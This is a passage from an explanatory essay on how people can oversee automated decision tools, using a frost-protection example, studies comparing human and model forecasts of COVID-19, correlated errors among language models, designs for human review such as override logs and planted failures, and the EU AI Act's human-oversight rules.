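This guarantee covers an average, so an occasional result can still be very bad. At a forecast of 100%, the grower buys at once, and pays ten times the best possible cost if the forecast is wrong and the need lasts one night. To limit such losses, the rule can allow for a calibration error. If it allows for ten percentage points, a grower with a 90% forecast hires for 4.5 nights instead of 3.3, and the cost can never exceed 4.3 times the best possible cost, but the limit on the average ratio for that forecast rises from 1.6 to 2.1.

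Newer rules use the prediction more fully. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adapts the limits to each prediction, which improved on the 2018 rule in simulations. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) lets an expert supply a prior, which the rule updates as the days pass. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) covers a tool that gives a probability for every possible number of days but may not be trustworthy.

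Apart from the optional expert prior, these rules need no human judgement once the user has chosen the settings. They work because the error shows up gradually, as the nights of hire add up, but a single frost can kill the whole crop without any such warning.

### What a person has to do to stop a failure

To stop a failure, a person must judge the case correctly when the tool is wrong, notice that something is wrong, and act before the damage is done. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the person stops only about 51% of failures.

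Noticing a tool's failures is harder than a person's general record suggests, because people and tools often make correlated errors, misled by the same cases. Suppose a person watching for frost misses 10% of all frosts but 60% of the ones the tool misses. Their overall record would suggest that they catch 90% of the tool's misses, but they catch only 40%.

People notice a tool's failures more easily when they can see facts that the tool has wrong, as the child-welfare workers studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues could. They also get little practice at catching failures that are rare. If a frost system fails on one night in 1,000 and the frost season lasts 60 nights, a grower will face a failure about once in 17 years.

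Zillow had people in its home-buying process, but BloombergQuint reports that they couldn't keep up once purchases doubled. An automated system can increase its output much faster than a company can hire people to check it.

### People and models in epidemics

Supporters of human checks often argue that people cope better than models when conditions are unfamiliar. Researchers could test this during COVID-19, because people and computer models forecast the same figures every week. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasts made by a small group of researchers and volunteers from October 2020 to March 2021 with a combined forecast from other teams' models. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) repeats the exercise over 13 weeks in summer 2021.

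Both studies used a score that penalises ranges for being too wide or missing the outcome. Here are the people's scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the models' score, so that a figure below 1 means the people did better:

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, scored on absolute numbers | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, scored on a logarithmic scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

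In the first study, people forecast cases better than the models did, but the models did better on deaths, which follow earlier cases in a fairly regular way. In the UK, whether people or models did better depended on the scoring scale. Scores based on absolute numbers depend mostly on the weeks around the July peak, while the logarithmic scale gives more weight to proportional errors when numbers are low. The UK comparison also slightly understates any difference between people and models, because the combined model forecast included the people's forecast.

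Protection against large failures depends on the spread of the scores as well as the average. In Germany and Poland, people's scores for cases varied 24% less than the models', so people made fewer very bad forecasts. In the UK, on absolute numbers, people's scores varied about 25% more. Together, the two studies don't show that people avoid large errors more reliably than models do.

People had one clear advantage over the models when German cases stopped rising in November 2020. Neither had predicted the turn, but people adjusted their forecasts fastest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the human forecasters may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and a change in testing rules. Such knowledge is like the broken leg in Meehl's example. It didn't help with the UK peak in July 2021, which people and models both overshot badly.

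People were also too sure of themselves. In Germany and Poland, their 90% ranges contained the number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Someone who uses such a range to plan hospital beds will run short much more often than they expect. In the first study, a median of only six people contributed to each forecast.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few models had published predictions, so human judgement was often the only forecast available. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed US disease modellers from February to May 2020. The experts' combined central estimates of US deaths by the end of the year ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, below the reported total of 336,802. But their ranges included that total in all five surveys, and in mid-March they already gave a 45% chance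 of more than 250,000 deaths. The ranges were therefore a useful warning to planners, who would have prepared for too small an epidemic if they had read only the central estimate.

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, but still substantially underestimated its size.

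Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, asked experts to forecast the spread of the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019–20. On average, the experts did about as well as two mathematical models. But they gave the district of Beni no chance of exceeding 20 cases in January, and it had 22. Several of them had recently been in the outbreak area, so local knowledge didn't prevent the mistake.

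All these comparisons used older models. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), 14 forecasting methods, most of them AI-generated, beat the official US combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions over three weeks. The test was short, and the disease was familiar by then. The 14 were also picked by their scores over the same three weeks, which may overstate their lead (the optimizer's curse). Still, people's advantage in forecasting cases in 2020 may not hold against today's models. AI ensembles have also beaten the physics ensemble on record heat, so unfamiliar conditions don't always favour older methods.

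### When everyone uses the same tool

Suppose 100 growers each use a frost system that fails in 5% of years. If the systems fail independently, about five growers lose their crop in a typical year, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in a million. If all the growers instead rely on the same forecast, there is a 5% chance each year that all 100 lose their crops. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared forecast could bankrupt an insurer or bank that can cover only 20 lost crops.

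No single grower has much reason to prevent these shared failures, because each is better off with the most accurate tool. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a formal result from 2021, by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, less consistent judgements would. Using different systems isn't always worthwhile, though. If the alternatives each failed in 15% of years, the growers would avoid failing together but lose three times as many crops on average. Variety is most useful when several models are equally accurate but disagree about individual cases, which the same paper notes is common. Different users can then choose different models without reducing average accuracy.

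Buying AI models from different companies may not protect against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o and models of the same generation from Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found correlated errors, especially between models from the same company and between larger models.

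How alarming such figures are depends on what we would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree partly because some questions are hard for all of them. Whatever its cause, the correlation still matters to the user, because a second model that errs on the same questions gives little protection.

Human checks add variety only while people think for themselves. If 100 growers each ask the same chatbot whether to override the frost system, they may all make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasters on Metaculus and found none that it could distinguish from ordinary learning. But it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people had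 used a chatbot for long.

### A second model, a fixed limit or a reversible step

A second model can do much of what a human checker does if it uses different data or methods. Suppose two forecasts each miss 10% of frosts, and the grower lights the heaters if either predicts one. If the misses are independent, only 1% of frosts get past both. If the second forecast misses half of the frosts that the first one misses, 5% get past both. That is as good as a person who catches half of the first forecast's misses, and the second forecast can run all night. Using both forecasts produces more false alarms, which the grower can accept when a night's heating costs $2,000 and a frost costs $50,000.

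A fixed limit is simpler still. A thermostat in the orchard's coldest hollow could light the heaters at 1°C whatever the forecast. Ten extra nights of heating a season would cost $20,000, which is worth paying if the thermostat prevents more than two $50,000 losses every five years. It protects the crop from a faulty forecast without anyone having to find the fault. Similarly, a cap on the number of homes Zillow could buy each quarter would have reduced its losses even if nobody had known that the prices were wrong. A cap is useless if managers raise it whenever business looks good, and it costs money when the tool is right.

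The limit must depend on something the system can measure before the decision. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the true size of a prediction's error often becomes known too late to guide the decision. It recommends early indicators, constraints or fallback rules that users can reverse.

Reversible steps suit decisions where the evidence arrives slowly. Before replanting a whole orchard with the top-rated variety, the grower could plant 5% of it and wait for the first crops. If the estimate is badly wrong, the grower loses a twentieth as much. Because the trial's measurements played no part in choosing the variety, they also correct for the optimizer's curse. The grower gives up some early profit if the variety is good, and a small trial doesn't help with a decision that must be all or nothing, such as whether to heat the orchard tonight.

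For a danger that the grower can identify and measure, such as cold air in the hollow, a thermostat is usually better protection than a tired person. But a thermostat can't respond to conditions it wasn't designed to detect. If a thief has emptied the fuel tank, it will still signal the heaters to light at 1°C, while a grower who walks through the orchard at dusk might notice the theft in time to buy more fuel.

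## How can a human check be arranged so that it works?

Whoever sets up a human check chooses what the person sees, when they see it and which cases reach them, and therefore which failures they can catch. For example, a grower who walks through the orchard at dusk may notice an empty fuel tank that they would miss if they just tapped "yes" on a phone at midnight, although both arrangements put a human in the loop.

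### Showing the probability

A grower who would act on a 4% chance of frost can miss a 15% chance if their phone shows only "no frost expected". Thresholds vary among professionals too. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of emergency managers who considered a hypothetical storm. About 30% of them would start preparing when the storm's probability was 50%, and about 35% would wait until it reached 70%.

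Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested the alternative with a game about road salt, which LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes in full. In the first experiment, 304 students managed a town's roads for 120 winter days. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $6,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a forecast temperature, and some saw more. The table gives their average loss per day compared with the best possible decision:

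| Shown with the temperature | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 |
| Advice to salt or not | $127 | $459 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Chance of freezing, as "20 out of 100 days like this" | $89 | $320 |

Players who saw a probability also trusted the forecasts more. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that such benefits don't depend on higher education.

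The table covers only players who got the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference. Probabilities also didn't help with the closest decisions. When the chance of freezing was 17–23%, players who could see it salted less often than the others. The few who described a cut-off for salting put it at about 30% on average, so a 20% chance looked safe to them.

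Following the advice always gave the lowest expected cost. A player who always followed it would have had a loss of zero in this table, but most didn't, and explaining the arithmetic behind the advice in a second experiment didn't significantly improve decisions. A road service with exactly these costs would do better to salt automatically. Displaying probabilities makes more sense for users who have different costs or know something the forecast leaves out, and it takes little extra work if the tool already produces calibrated probabilities. The grower's screen could also show the 4% threshold beside the forecast, which might prevent the mistake at low probabilities, though these three experiments didn't test that.

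### Recording your own estimate first

People who see the tool's answer before they have thought about the case may just accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to prevent this in an experiment with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion at once. Three others made people pause: they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

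| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the pause, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions instead of 64%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse on the questions the AI got right, answering roughly 67% of them correctly instead of 72%. Both groups with AI also did worse than the AI's own 75%. The study is only indirect evidence for writing down an estimate first, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them. People found the designs with a pause more complex to use. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the gain on questions the AI got wrong was clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

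Another drawback of recording an estimate first is that people then usually move only about a third of the way towards advice, which is too little when the tool is much more accurate than they are. The grower can avoid this by entering 3°C before seeing the tool's 1°C and letting software weight the two estimates according to the grower's and the tool's past errors.

### Sending each case to the person or the tool

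A third arrangement avoids combining the two judgements at all. Computer scientists call it learning to defer: a program looks at each case and decides whether the tool or a person should handle it. If every mistake costs the same, the program should send case x to the person when

P(person is right | x) − P(tool is right | x) > cost of the person's time / cost of a mistake

If a review costs $20 and a mistake costs $1,000, the review is worth paying for only when the person is more than two percentage points more likely than the tool to be right. A low chance that the tool is right isn't enough to justify a review. A person should review a case where the tool has a 90% chance of being right and the person has a 97% chance, but not one where the tool has a 60% chance and the person has a 55% chance.

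The first probability in the rule is the hard one to estimate, because it requires records of people deciding similar cases without the tool. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough because, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains, people can predict worse than an algorithm and still have information that it lacks.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find that information. They first sort cases into groups within which the available algorithms cannot tell which outcomes are more likely. They then check whether people's judgements still track the outcomes within each group. Suppose 100 nights all have a 20% frost forecast, and nothing in the tool's data separates them. The grower expects frost on 25 of these nights, and it comes on 12 of the 25 and on eight of the other 75. The forecast should therefore rise to 48% when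 the grower expects frost and fall to 11% when the grower does not. This change cuts the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.134.

Let Y be the outcome, H the person's prediction, and α the largest covariance that any of the algorithms' predictions has with Y inside the group. Alur and colleagues prove that a straight-line formula based on H beats every one of those algorithms on expected squared error by at least

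4 × Cov(Y, H)² − 2α

In the frost example the covariance is 0.07 and α is zero, which guarantees a gain of 0.020. The actual gain is 0.026.

They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms and three radiologists to look for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists scored better on a measure of correlation with the truth. Even so, a hospital shouldn't necessarily let a radiologist decide those cases alone. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 false alarms but missed 17 real cases, so relying on that radiologist would have replaced one kind of error with almost as many of another. The radiologist's opinion is more useful here as evidence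 for adjusting the estimated probability of a collapse.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the idea to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had admitted 86% of them, though only about 42% turned out to need it. The researchers sorted patients into seven groups and considered every rule that admits, discharges or leaves to the doctor everyone in a group. Two of the 2,187 possible rules did as follows on 724 patients:

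| Doctors decide | Decisions automated | Admitted, of those who needed it | Admitted, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every group except the one at highest risk | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| In one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The first rule gave the same results as leaving every decision to the doctors. Per 1,000 patients, the second would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions and send home about ten more people who needed care. The second rule falls short of the 99% that clinical guidelines expect, so the researchers caution against using it for real patients. Its results may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the best rules using the same 724 patients on whom they report the results, which risks the optimizer's curse.

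### Limiting how far people can move the tool

People accept an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and a model's. Fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, and limiting the adjustment to two percentile points instead of ten made little difference. The people who could make adjustments forecast more accurately because more of them used the model.

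A two-point limit also means that no adjustment can add more than two points to the model's error. But it blocks the most useful overrides, such as the correction for a broken leg, while still allowing needless small changes. In the field studies of sales and weather forecasts, large changes helped more than small ones. The limit suits a workplace where staff have little private information and would otherwise ignore the tool. A sales team that learns about promotions before the software includes them needs nearly the opposite rule, with no small changes and a written reason for each large one.

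### Scoring every override

A written reason is most useful if someone later checks whether it was a good one. For each case, an override log records the tool's recommendation, the decision, the reason for any departure and the outcome. The value of an override is what following the tool would have cost, minus what the override cost. Suppose that over several years the grower has lit the heaters on 50 nights when the forecast was below the 4% threshold. Heating costs $2,000, and a frost without it costs $50,000:

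| Reason for lighting the heaters | Nights | Frosts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading in the hollow | 20 | 2 | +$60,000 |
| "It feels like frost" | 30 | 0 | −$60,000 |

The overrides as a whole were worth nothing, but the grower may have one good reason for overriding and one bad one. Even this isn't certain, because if frost came on 4% of the nights that felt like frost, which is the break-even rate, there would still be a 29% chance of no frost in 30 such nights.

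Larger organisations can pool their staff's overrides, and they need to because it takes many overrides to show whether they help. If 60% of overrides are right and the break-even rate is 50%, it takes about 200 to have an 80% chance of showing a benefit. The log should also include cases where the person agreed with the tool, because otherwise it misses the tool's errors that nobody caught.

Frost forecasts are easy to score because a thermometer outside the heated area shows what would have happened without heating. An employer has no such record of how rejected applicants would have performed. Where the stakes allow, the employer could follow the tool's recommendation in a random share of the cases that recruiters want to override, and compare the results.

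Showing people their scores may not change their behaviour much, since manufacturers' staff kept making harmful changes to forecasts even after seeing the sales figures. A manager can instead use the log to allow overrides only for reasons that have improved past forecasts. Staff who fear a bad score may stop overriding even when they have good evidence, so it is safer to score reasons than individuals.

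### Keeping the person in practice

All these arrangements assume that the person can still do the job, but their skill may decline once they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not in others. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

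The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to nearly 1,400, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the AI helps at all, that points to some other cause, such as workload or a different mix of patients. Critics also doubt that doctors who have each done thousands of colonoscopies could lose their skill in three months. The doctors may instead have paid less attention once they were used to the AI's highlights, which would still harm patients but might be easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI, then compare how both groups perform without it.

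People who check a tool also get little practice if it rarely fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator must take over in just the situations the machine can't handle. Rarity also makes failures harder to see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. A reviewer who misses a failure may never hear about it, so reviewers learn very little even from the failures that do occur.

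Airport security has a partial remedy. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was fake. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 cases a day from a tool that fails once in 1,000. A real failure comes up about once every 20 working days, but planting one failure in every 50 cases gives the reviewer daily practice. It also lets the organisation estimate how many failures the reviewer catches, and so whether the check is worth its cost. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted failures, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. This estimate will be too high if the planted failures are easier to spot than the real ones, and someone has to make sure nobody acts on a fake case.

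Recording an estimate before seeing the tool's answer gives some of the same practice without withholding the tool from anyone. Learning to defer can reduce practice, because it may leave people with only the difficult cases, so that new staff never learn from easy ones.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition,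 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the problems behind the delay partly to late technical standards. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Before the amendment passed, critics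 interviewed in Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) warned that some hiring systems might never have to comply.

The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that those using high-risk systems must still ensure that the overseers are competent.

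Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because a reviewer who knows about the bias still doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even with a well-designed screen, a reviewer can miss errors if the employer allows only 30 seconds per case.

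Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He concludes that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing the tool when it fails. Green would instead make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

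Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the Act requires oversight in addition to a sound tool. It sets separate requirements for the system itself, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after developers have met them. People do sometimes catch such failures, as the child-welfare workers did when their screens showed faulty scores. If the overseer has the power to reverse decisions, someone who has lost a job or a loan also has a person to appeal to, which is valuable even if average accuracy doesn't improve.

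The reply addresses the claim that oversight can't work, but not the worry that it may fail without anyone noticing. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but sets no test of whether they do. A regulator could require such a test before a system goes into use, for example one that measures what share of planted failures reviewers catch at their normal workload.
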